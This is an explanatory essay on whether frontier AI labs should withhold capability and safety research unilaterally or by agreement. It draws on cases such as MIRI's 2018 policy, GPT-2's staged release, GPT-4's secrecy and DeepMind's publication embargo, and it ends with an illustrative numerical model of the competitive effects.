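# Should frontier AI labs restrict research disclosure alone or together?

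## What labs withhold, and what it means to act alone or together

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, are companies that train some of the most capable artificial intelligence models. They also do research, and each lab chooses how much of it to disclose through papers, reports, code or talks. In the 2010s, labs usually published their research, much as universities do. For example, Google researchers published a paper in 2017 introducing the transformer, the design underlying today's large language models. Labs have since begun to withhold much of what they learn about building advanced models. Their reasons seem to be largely commercial, but some people who worry about the dangers of AI would like labs to withhold more, and to choose what they withhold by how dangerous it is.

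A lab can immediately restrict what it publishes without waiting for others. But if its rivals keep publishing, or soon make the same discoveries, its restraint may protect nobody and may mainly help less careful companies. Labs could also restrict publication together, or a government could require them to.

### What a lab can disclose

Capability methods are the architectures, training methods and data-selection recipes that make models more capable. Safety findings concern how to make a model behave as intended, how to test it for danger and how people get around its safeguards. A lab may also find results that would help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, sometimes just by setting a strong model to look for them. Labs also have test results, which are a given model's scores, and the model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone who holds them run the model.

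A lab can be open about some of these and closed about the rest. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that firms may release code and weights but withhold the training data or the systems they use for evaluation. Outsiders then have a working model but can't reproduce it. Sometimes a lab instead explains a training method but never releases a model. The dispute over restricting research is about capability methods, safety findings and results useful for attacks. Releasing weights, which hands over a finished product, raises different problems, as does reporting test scores to customers and regulators.

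These categories overlap. A technique that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a lab could just as fairly call it safety research or capability research. A description of how a safeguard fails helps both the people trying to fix it and the people trying to get around it. Any policy of publishing safety work and withholding the rest therefore requires someone to decide which work counts as safety, and that person usually works for the lab.

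### Forms of withholding

The simplest way to withhold research is to say nothing about it. This is also the hardest to detect, because outsiders cannot tell a lab that is hiding a result from a lab that has none. An embargo is milder. The lab waits a set period after finishing the research before publishing it, as Google DeepMind has done with some of its papers. The lab can then use the method for months before everyone else gets it.

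A lab can also announce a result but leave out what others would need to reproduce it, such as the data, the code or the exact settings. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper addressed to one of the main machine-learning conferences, calls the current situation an "evidential inversion". In most of machine learning, the more consequential a claim is, the more firmly researchers expect to be able to rerun the work behind it, but the reverse is often true of safety claims about frontier models. The paper does not ask labs to release dangerous artefacts. A lab may have a good reason to withhold the questions in a test of a model's knowledge of pathogens, for example, but readers of the report still have to take the lab's word for the result.

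Finally, organisations in a closed sharing group exchange information with each other but not with the public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, is the main such group among frontier labs. Just Security lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members, and notes that SpaceXAI and all startups and smaller companies are outside it. Information shared only within such a group is unavailable to everyone else, including university researchers who might have found mistakes in it.

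### How little companies publish

In July 2026, John Ioannidis, who studies the practice of science at Stanford, and colleagues posted on the preprint server bioRxiv a count of papers from all 317 private AI companies that were valued at more than $1 billion and existed at some point between 1998 and 2025. 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI startups have never published a research paper"), reports that the team searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints, and kept those with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. Those positions usually go to the people who did or led the work, so the rule excludes papers to which a company made only a minor contribution.

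The final set contained 2,077 publications, of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed and 688 were preprints. More than half of the companies had none. The top 5% of companies, about 16, received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the inclusion rule. Together, the companies published roughly one in a thousand of the AI papers that appeared in 2025.

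The study is good evidence that most highly valued AI companies contribute little to the scientific literature, but weak evidence about how much the handful of frontier labs hold back. It did not count blog posts or technical reports, where many AI companies now publish their research. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, said that startups move too fast for peer review, which can take months or years. For Ghosh, the venue matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check the work and build on it, which a count of papers cannot measure. The sample also covers only private companies, so it leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft, and most of the 317 companies it includes are nowhere near the frontier. And a total over 28 years cannot show whether any particular lab has become more secretive.

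The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) addresses that narrower matter more directly, though it gives no count. According to the report, the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how developers build, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, and they know least about systems that companies use only internally. The report also acknowledges that companies must sometimes limit disclosure to protect trade secrets.

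Labs have a commercial reason to withhold research. Commenting on the Ioannidis study, Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, said that patents let drug companies publish findings and still own them, whereas AI companies often gain little by revealing a technical advance. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta cited the transformer paper as the standard cautionary example, because Google patented parts of the technology but nobody paid Google for it.

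### Four arrangements

In July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks on cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep online data private. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had found both, and Anthropic decided on its own how to disclose them. One attack halves the effective key strength of HAWK, a digital signature scheme under consideration as a US standard. The other is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. By Anthropic's account, it told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and then released both papers in full, with working demonstration code for the HAWK attack. The choice to publish was fairly easy because neither attack threatened any system in use. In its post about the attacks, Anthropic asked what researchers should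 do when a model finds a flaw that attackers could exploit immediately, and said that academia, government and industry would all need to help answer.

Several labs can also restrict disclosure at the same time without agreeing to do so. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported on a study that found companies across the AI industry withholding key information. The incentives Ahmed described are enough to explain such a pattern. If each company gains little by publishing, each will gradually disclose less for its own reasons, and the result may look just like an agreement to outsiders. The law treats the two very differently, because antitrust rules on dealings between competitors chiefly concern agreements.

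Actual agreement is rarer. The members of the Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that very few details of how it works are public. It is an imperfect example of coordinated restriction, because the members promised to share information with each other, not to keep capability methods out of print. Felstead's list of ways labs might collaborate includes exchanging safety techniques, reporting incidents and agreeing to pause development, which are very different things to ask of a competitor.

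Governments have set rules on disclosure in other fields for decades. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publishing it would harm national security. For AI, Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, includes official review before publication among 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with an international agreement to halt the most dangerous development. The restrictions Scher discusses go well beyond disclosure, because governments would forbid some research altogether. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved partners, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI complied. That request restricted access to a product and did not affect OpenAI's freedom to publish its research.

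### Why withholding differs from slowing down

Arguments for coordination among labs usually start from the "race to the bottom", in which competitors each lower a standard, such as how thoroughly they test a product, because the others have lowered theirs or soon might. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how this could happen in AI. Careful development takes time and money, so a company that cuts back on safety work moves faster and improves its expected place in the race. This worsens the expected place of everyone else, which gives them a reason to cut back too. In the worst case, this continues until winning is barely worth it to the winner. Drug companies also want to reach the market early, but the paper suggests that regulation, liability and market pressure stop them from racing in this way by making them bear more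 of the cost of unsafe products.

A race to the bottom is one example of a collective action problem, a situation in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Suppose two labs each choose between testing a model carefully and rushing it out. If both are careful, each gains 3 units. If both rush, each gains 2, since accidents and distrust shrink the market. If only one rushes, it gains 4 and its rival gains 1. Each lab gains one more unit by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Not every collective action problem needs to be solved. Askell and colleagues observe that a price war has the same structure, and customers mostly benefit from it.

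Slowing development has the same structure. The lab that slows loses ground, while everyone shares the safety benefit. Most of the 2026 debate is about this problem. More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026), and state lawmakers call for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), AI may be safer if all labs slow together, but a lab that slows alone risks defeat. Lawfare describes a coordinated pause as, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

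Withholding a capability method does not have this structure, because a lab can gain by doing it alone. Suppose a new training method is worth 3 to a lab while nobody else has it, and 1 once a rival has it too. The lab does better by keeping quiet, whether or not other labs promise to do the same. Askell and colleagues make the general point that a company that can keep its innovations secret can win a larger share of the market by continuing to offer the better product, while later companies can save effort by building on the leader's research. Secrecy reduces that saving. It also has drawbacks, since researchers want credit for their work and outsiders who read a paper may improve on it, so the lab will not always profit. Still, slowing down almost by definition means giving something up, whereas a lab that says it is withholding a capability method out of caution may be serving its shareholders.

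Labs therefore have different reasons to act together on slowing down and on withholding research. They might need an agreement to slow down because a lab that does so alone puts itself at a disadvantage. If they need an agreement to withhold, it is mainly because withholding alone may not work, since the information gets out if even one rival publishes the same method or the same instructions for an attack.

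For safety findings, the cooperative act is normally to publish, because every lab's models become safer when a good technique spreads. A lab may still be tempted to keep a technique as a selling point or to hide a finding that embarrasses it. If every lab does this, each has to repeat work that another has already done or go without it. Labs that withhold safety findings independently could therefore create another race to the bottom, and a helpful agreement would commit them to disclose more.

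Withholding can still affect the pace of development, because rivals that learn less from a leading lab may progress more slowly or spend more to catch up. The leader's behaviour could change too. Askell and colleagues note, from research on races without a finishing line, that the further the front-runner is ahead of second place, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. A lab that protected its lead by secrecy could use some of that lead for testing, if its managers and investors were willing to let the gap narrow.

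## The case for closing alone

A lab can leave a training method out of next month's paper, whereas an agreement with its competitors might take years to negotiate and then fail. People who want labs to withhold capability research without such an agreement accept that other labs may keep publishing, but argue that withholding still does some good.

### Why withhold when others publish

Anyone can read a published paper, so a lab cannot publish a method only for careful developers. A company that skips safety tests learns as much from the paper as a university does. If the company would have needed a year to find the method itself, publication saves it up to a year. Labs do not all discover the same things at the same time, so even if others keep publishing, each paper a lab withholds slows at least the rivals who would have relied on it.

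Secrecy can also protect a lab's lead, giving it more time for safety work. A lab 12 months ahead of its nearest rival can test a model for six months and still release first. If its papers help the rival close the gap to two months, testing for six months would put the lab four months behind, and its managers will probably want to test for less time. This argument assumes that the leading lab is more careful than its rivals.

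Closing alone may also change the norms around publishing. Where publishing is routine, a lab that withholds results looks secretive or self-important, so several labs might be willing to hold back dangerous work but not to go first. A lab that goes first and explains its reasons makes the same choice easier for the others. On this view, closing alone is a way to get other labs to restrict disclosure too, so it fails if none of them follow.

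### MIRI stops publishing by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI under control. In November 2018 it decided to keep most of its results internal unless staff chose to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about dangerous AI research.

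Nate Soares explained the policy in MIRI's *2018 Update*. The main difficulty was that nobody could tell in advance which safety insights would also make AI more capable. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower bound for each result, so that users know how large the error can be. It does not make computers faster, and an insight like that is safe to share. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but the people who developed machine learning relied on it. MIRI thought its own work might resemble either, and that finding out which could take years, so it preferred long delays before publishing.

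MIRI had practical reasons too. Its researchers reported thinking more freely in closed sessions, because in public work they had been avoiding any idea that might have a dangerous use. They also saw little point in spending time explaining half-formed ideas that few outsiders used.

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, but still to speed up MIRI's research overall. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, and researchers elsewhere might waste time rediscovering what MIRI had already found. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the policy did speed up the research, because MIRI kept most of the work private. By 2024, as commenters on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* discussed, MIRI had turned towards policy and outreach, the kind of work it had set aside in 2018.

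### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

Three months after MIRI's announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes this decision to concerns about misuse, such as fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and hoped to start a discussion about publication norms like those in biotechnology and cybersecurity. It expected other researchers to be able to reproduce the model, but wanted to limit how many could do so at first and to gain time.

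OpenAI was therefore mostly restricting a finished model and the materials used to build it. The paper described the main idea, which was to scale up the company's previous model more than tenfold, so GPT-2 is a weaker test of withholding capability research than its fame suggests.

OpenAI used what it called a staged release for GPT-2, publishing versions with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and finally 1.5 billion parameters over nine months. Four outside research groups studied the models during that time. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions on a 10-point scale. The three larger models scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, and the small increase between the last two made the company more willing to release the largest. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2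 to write propaganda for four ideologies.

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, then trained and released a 1.5-billion-parameter model before OpenAI released its own. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, provided by Google, and says they had no prior experience of language modelling. They adapted code from GROVER, a similar model whose developers had also held back the largest version.

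### What the GPT-2 decision achieved

OpenAI said in its August update that nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. The Brown students released one before November. Withholding GPT-2 therefore kept a model of that size from the public for six to nine months, and researchers used some of that time to study how to detect machine-written text and how convincing people found it.

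It is much harder to show that the delay prevented any harm. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own account of the process, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) found no direct misuse of GPT-2 in the public forums they monitored. They did find people with little technical skill discussing misuse, which they thought media attention to GPT-2's announcement had prompted, but this discussion had declined by mid-May. The delay may have worked, but nobody seemed to be misusing the smaller models that were already public, so the danger may have been small. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

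Jack Clark, who took part in OpenAI's decision to withhold the larger versions of GPT-2 and later moved to Anthropic, looked back on it in a 2024 essay. He drew a comparison with financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right (quoted in Willison, *GPT-2 five years later*, 2024). By then, researchers could train the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI never withheld, for about $20 (Willison, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, 2024).

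The better evidence in OpenAI's favour concerns norms. Hugging Face limited its release of a chatbot, and the developers of GROVER kept back their largest model, a choice that Lawfare attributes partly to OpenAI's argument. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a model about as large as those already public. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would release his own version on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His model was weaker than the original, but he wrote in an addendum that releasing it would still undermine his message.

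So other developers did follow, within months and without any agreement, but a single group that disagreed was enough to break the norm. Gokaslan and Cohen reasoned that many people could replicate GPT-2, and that large language models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text, so releasing one would help defenders. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, and the students' substitute, OpenWebText, outlasted their model and became a standard resource. In early 2023 it was the most downloaded of 20,000 datasets on Hugging Face, with about 1.2 million downloads that February, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Gokaslan attributed this success to OpenAI's refusal to publish its own data.

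The lesson OpenAI drew from GPT-2 complicates the case for closing alone. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the effect of one lab's publication decision often depends on what other labs decide. Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI did not know how soon others would publish something similar, and afterwards it mostly could not find out how replication efforts were going. The Brown students said they had tried several times to contact GPT-2's developers without success. OpenAI recommended that labs set up channels to discuss unpublished work with each other. It also conceded that obscurity was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2, because motivated people could replicate the model.

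Some researchers still recommended staged release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), but it needs good security. The paper reports that Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The company first let people use the model only on a hosted service, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

### GPT-4 and two reasons for silence

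OpenAI already had a popular product and large competitors when it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the computing power used in training, and how the company built the dataset and trained the model. OpenAI briefly cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons. It also reported research findings without the details needed to reproduce them. For instance, it said it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power or less, but did not describe the infrastructure that made this possible.

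The safety reason had some substance. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI said it had spent six months on safety research and testing before the launch, partly because it worried about a race to the bottom on safety. It had also asked expert forecasters how to avoid speeding up such a race. One of their suggestions was to wait another six months, which OpenAI did not do. A lab that uses its lead for safety work has to delay its product, and OpenAI seems to have used some of its lead this way.

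Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told James Vincent of The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" for secrecy "as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models became powerful enough to cause great harm easily. He said that OpenAI had been flatly wrong to favour openness in its early years. Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* also records a third possible motive, that describing training data may invite copyright lawsuits. Sutskever replied that OpenAI treated training data as technology and kept it secret for much the same reason as the number of parameters.

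Critics thought the silence could itself make GPT-4 less safe. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI told Vincent that people could not judge where the model would fail without knowing its training data, and compared it to a self-driving car that might never have seen snow. Sutskever agreed that it would be useful for more people to study the models, and said that OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for that purpose. This access lets outsiders test a model's behaviour, but it would not show them the training data, which was Schmidt's concern.

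### Guarding algorithmic secrets

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued forcefully for secrecy in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 work *Situational Awareness*. He worried mainly about the Chinese government. He estimated that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a lab that keeps two years of progress to itself gains as much as it would from having about ten times the computing power, and four years of progress is worth about a hundred times. By comparison, US export controls on chips perhaps tripled the cost of computing for Chinese labs. Aschenbrenner therefore thought it strange to restrict the chips but let the algorithms leak.

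He also gave the clearest figures for the argument that a lead provides time for safety work. He wrote that the US would have a reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe if it led by one or two years, and could perhaps spend an extra six months on research into controlling it. He thought a lead of one or two months would leave no such margin.

Aschenbrenner's historical example comes from the Second World War. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it might work in a nuclear reactor. Leo Szilard urged him to keep the result secret. Fermi thought the idea absurd but eventually agreed. The next year Walther Bothe, in Germany, made the same measurement incorrectly and concluded that graphite would not work. Without Fermi's figures to check against, the German project pursued heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner considers a decisive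 mistake.

The example shows that one withheld result can matter a great deal, but its effect depended on luck, because a correct measurement by Bothe would have made Fermi's silence pointless. A modern lab would need its rivals to make a similar mistake, or at least to be slow. The GPT-2 replications show how quickly others can catch up when they already know roughly what to do.

Aschenbrenner believed that the leading labs had already stopped publishing their advances by 2024. He worried more about theft and gossip, and wanted labs to vet their staff, limit who knew what and eventually accept government help. He thought this was feasible, since perhaps only dozens of people need the implementation details of any one breakthrough, and trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour. RAND, a US research organisation, is less hopeful. Its report on the subject points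 out that insights are far harder to contain than a model's weights, because a lab can keep the weights in one place, while insights are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

Even Aschenbrenner did not think that each lab would do enough alone. A lab whose security measures slowed its research by 10% might lose ground to American competitors that took none, although the United States would be better off if all the labs accepted the delay. Declining to publish may be free or even profitable, but keeping a secret from a determined spy is expensive, and he was arguing for collective action on that kind of security.

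### Google DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher who could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now.

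DeepMind blocked some papers from publication. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that these included papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models, and papers that compared it unfavorably with competitors. ITdaily says the purpose was to keep Google's competitive edge.

A six-month embargo like DeepMind's is a modest restriction. By Aschenbrenner's estimate, six months of algorithmic progress is equivalent to having about 1.8 times as much computing power, and DeepMind would gain that advantage only over rivals who would otherwise have relied on its papers. Someone who favours closing alone for safety's sake could still welcome the embargo, whatever DeepMind's reasons, because less careful developers would get the methods later.

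### Telling caution from commerce

Withholding research can also be profitable, so outsiders cannot tell from the act alone whether a lab is being careful. This suspicion dates back to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. A day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic researchers had reacted mostly badly, and that some saw no reason for withholding the model except to generate media hype.

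Outsiders can learn more about motives from choices where caution and profit conflict. MIRI had no product to protect and expected its policy to make fundraising harder, so its stated worries are easy to believe. A lab that cared mainly about safety would also be quick to publish test results and slow to suppress unflattering ones. DeepMind does poorly by this standard. It reportedly held back papers that made Gemini look bad, and it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. Google had promised at an international summit the year before to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) says that a simplified six-page card followed three weeks later.

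A lab could also let someone else examine its reasons. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to give further technical details to third parties, who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details, but that individual companies shouldn't be making these decisions and independent third parties should have a larger role.

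Company policy can also change with the market. In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had shaken the industry, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company was on the wrong side of history about openness, less than two years after Sutskever had called openness a mistake. Asked whether OpenAI might publish more of its research, Altman favoured the idea, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025).

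A lab's motives may not matter if the only aim is to keep know-how from a reckless rival, who lacks the method either way. They matter much more if the lab is supposed to use its lead to improve safety, because a company that withholds research for profit has no particular reason to use the time for testing. Motives also matter for norms. Leahy withheld his model because he came to believe OpenAI was trying to do the right thing, and he would have had little reason to do the same for a company protecting its sales.

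## The case that closing alone helps less cautious rivals

A lab that stops publishing keeps its methods from rivals, but it may also lose good researchers, useful criticism and influence over the field. Critics of closing alone believe these losses can outweigh the gain. They claim that a careful lab loses ground to less careful ones if it withholds capability research while they keep publishing. This claim is false if missing the careful lab's papers hurts its rivals more than not publishing hurts the careful lab.

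Critics also worry that rivals will not learn the careful lab's safety methods. That would make the rivals' models more dangerous even if the rivals did not improve their competitive position.

### Researchers who want to publish

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) argued that AI researchers prefer to work where they can publish, partly because published papers show other employers what they can do. He thought this motive was probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing their abilities. A lab that restricts publication while others publish may therefore have to pay more for the same researchers or settle for weaker ones.

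The best recent figures concern Google DeepMind, which imposed its six-month embargo on some papers in 2025. In August 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported findings from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. In 2022–23 DeepMind accounted for 49% of hires into these roles in Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%. Zeki found no steeper drop for a major lab in any region. Worldwide, DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left in the most recent 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

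Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care most about research. But the timing does not prove that the rules caused the decline. Both comparisons start about two years before the Financial Times reported the embargo in April 2025, so some of the decline may predate the rules. Some people might also have left even if DeepMind had let them publish everything. Current and former staff gave Nolan several other explanations, including large cash offers from rivals, poor morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Google had also reorganised DeepMind around its Gemini models, and one former engineer said that people who thought they had joined a research lab were suddenly asked to build products. Thirteen of the 29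 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, have left, but DeepMind had also moved most of the 29 to other work.

The fall in DeepMind's share of hires also partly reflects its competitors' growth. Research and engineering staff grew by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic, both from much smaller bases, compared with 27% at DeepMind. DeepMind's share could therefore fall even if it kept hiring steadily.

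The places researchers go when they leave also don't fit the theory well. Those who left mainly to publish would have little reason to choose OpenAI, which disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. Yet OpenAI hired 5.7 people for every one it lost in 2025, and Anthropic hired 22. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is true, a lab that restricts disclosure for reasons its staff respect might lose few people.

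A better test would compare departure rates before and after the new rules for DeepMind researchers who often published and engineers who rarely did. If the rules mattered, the rate should have risen more among the researchers.

### Criticism, tools and norms

Bostrom suggested that secrecy might harm safety work more than capability work. A developer gets plenty of objective feedback about what its model can do but less about whether the model is safe, so it can more easily fool itself about safety. Outsiders can correct this bias. They may also put more of their effort into safety, because they have less to gain from making the product more capable. Bostrom added that the argument could reverse for an unusually altruistic group, since openness might let in people who care less about safety than its own staff do.

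This is a good reason to expect a closed lab to make more safety mistakes, but a weaker reason to expect rivals to overtake it. If outsiders mainly help with safety, losing their help might barely slow the lab. It could stay ahead and release a model with a flaw that an outsider would have found, which may be worse than falling behind. The loss also depends on what the lab withholds, because outsiders can test a model's behaviour without knowing how the lab trained it.

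Labs that publish may also gain influence over the field's tools and norms. When Bostrom wrote, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu had released software platforms for building machine-learning systems. A company can profit from giving software away if this increases demand for something it sells, such as technical support. It may also find it easier to hire people who already know its tools. A closed lab leaves some of this influence to others. After OpenAI withheld GPT-2's training text, for example, the two Brown students' substitute became a standard dataset.

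There is little evidence that such influence decides who leads. OpenAI suffered no obvious harm from the popularity of the students' dataset, and a lab can release useful tools while withholding its best training methods. Bostrom also thought that early openness might create a norm that developers would later find hard to abandon. The leading labs have since become much less open, so that norm seems to have been weak.

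### Safety methods that rivals never receive

Amodei's account of how Anthropic can make other companies safer depends partly on publishing safety techniques so that rivals can adopt them. Bostrom wrote that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", at least if it does not reveal too much else. He also expected labs to be relatively open about safety work, whatever they did with the rest of their research.

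Labs keep some safety research internal. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. A former OpenAI policy researcher said that the hurdles to publication were increasing and that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Nolan describes a Financial Times report that DeepMind's new publication rules particularly affected work that could expose weaknesses in products. Anthropic researchers have described more freedom to publish, but say that teams weigh a result's usefulness against the effort of writing it up.

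These accounts are mostly anecdotes, and outsiders cannot count results they have never seen. Many of the reasons for not publishing may be innocent. Writing a paper takes time, and some results are too minor to justify the effort. Others would be dangerous to release, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards. Some safety methods also improve capabilities. For example, training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, helped turn language models into profitable chatbots.

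A lab may also keep a safety technique to itself as a selling point, as self-driving car companies seem to have done. Sandhaus and colleagues concluded in 2025 that these companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

A lab can avoid much of this harm by publishing safety findings while withholding capability research, so the objection applies mainly to labs that withhold everything. Publishing safety findings may also do the least to make the most reckless rivals safer. They have good reason to copy a safety technique that improves a product at no extra cost, but they may ignore one that delays a release by three months.

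### A worked example with assumed numbers

All the numbers in this illustrative example are assumptions. Two labs each make 1 unit of progress a month through their own work. Each gains another s = 0.4 by reading the other's papers. A lab that closes while the other publishes loses d a month, because researchers leave and outsiders give it less help.

If both labs publish, each progresses by 1.4 units a month. If the careful lab closes alone, it can still read its rival's papers, so it progresses by 1 + s − d. The rival has no papers to read, so it progresses by 1. The careful lab's lead therefore changes by s − d each month.

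| Choice | Careful lab's monthly progress | Rival's monthly progress | Monthly change in careful lab's lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both publish | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Careful lab closes, d = 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | +0.3 |
| Careful lab closes, d = 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Both close | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

If both labs close, development slows from 1.4 units a month to 1.0, but neither lab gains on the other. These figures leave out d because researchers cannot leave for a rival that publishes, though in practice both labs would still miss some outside criticism.

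When s is larger than d, each lab has a reason to close whatever the other does, so labs need an agreement only when d is larger than s. Such an agreement would be fragile. At d = 0.5, a lab that broke it by publishing again would gain 0.1 a month on the lab that kept to it, because the closed lab would start losing researchers.

This conclusion assumes that labs care about their position relative to each other. A lab that cared only about its own speed would never close alone, because that would cut its progress from 1.4 to 1.4 − d. In the example, departing researchers also count only as a loss to the closed lab. If they speed up the rival they join, the closed lab does worse than s − d.

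The gain may also come before the loss, because rivals miss out as soon as a lab withholds a useful paper, while its researchers may take years to leave. Suppose d is 0.1 for the first year and 0.5 after that. The closed lab gains 3.6 units in the first year and then loses 0.1 a month, so its rival needs another three years to catch up. A lab that expected the most dangerous period to come soon might reasonably accept the later loss.

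We can add a third lab that always publishes, and assume that every lab gains 0.4 from each other lab that publishes. If the original two labs agree to close, each still loses d, because its researchers can leave for the third. Each closed lab progresses by 1.4 − d and the third lab by 1. At d = 0.5, both closed labs fall behind the third by 0.1 a month despite their agreement. To avoid this, they would need the third lab to join it.

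The third lab may also publish some of the methods that a closed lab is trying to withhold. If it publishes half of them, closing slows each rival by only 0.2 a month. At d = 0.3, a lab that would have gained 0.1 a month on a single rival instead loses 0.1 a month to each of the two rivals.

Nobody has measured s or d for a frontier lab. Zeki's figures can't be used to separate the effect of publication rules from everything else that happened at DeepMind. s will also be smaller if rivals can learn the same things in other ways, such as by distillation. One clue is that DeepMind tightened its rules to stop competitors benefiting from its research, without waiting for them to do the same. Its managers apparently believed that s was larger than d for the papers they held back.

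### What formal models find about information

Closing may give a careful lab a larger lead, but this helps only if the lab uses the lead for safety. In two models, how much safety competitors give up for speed depends on what they know about each other's capabilities.

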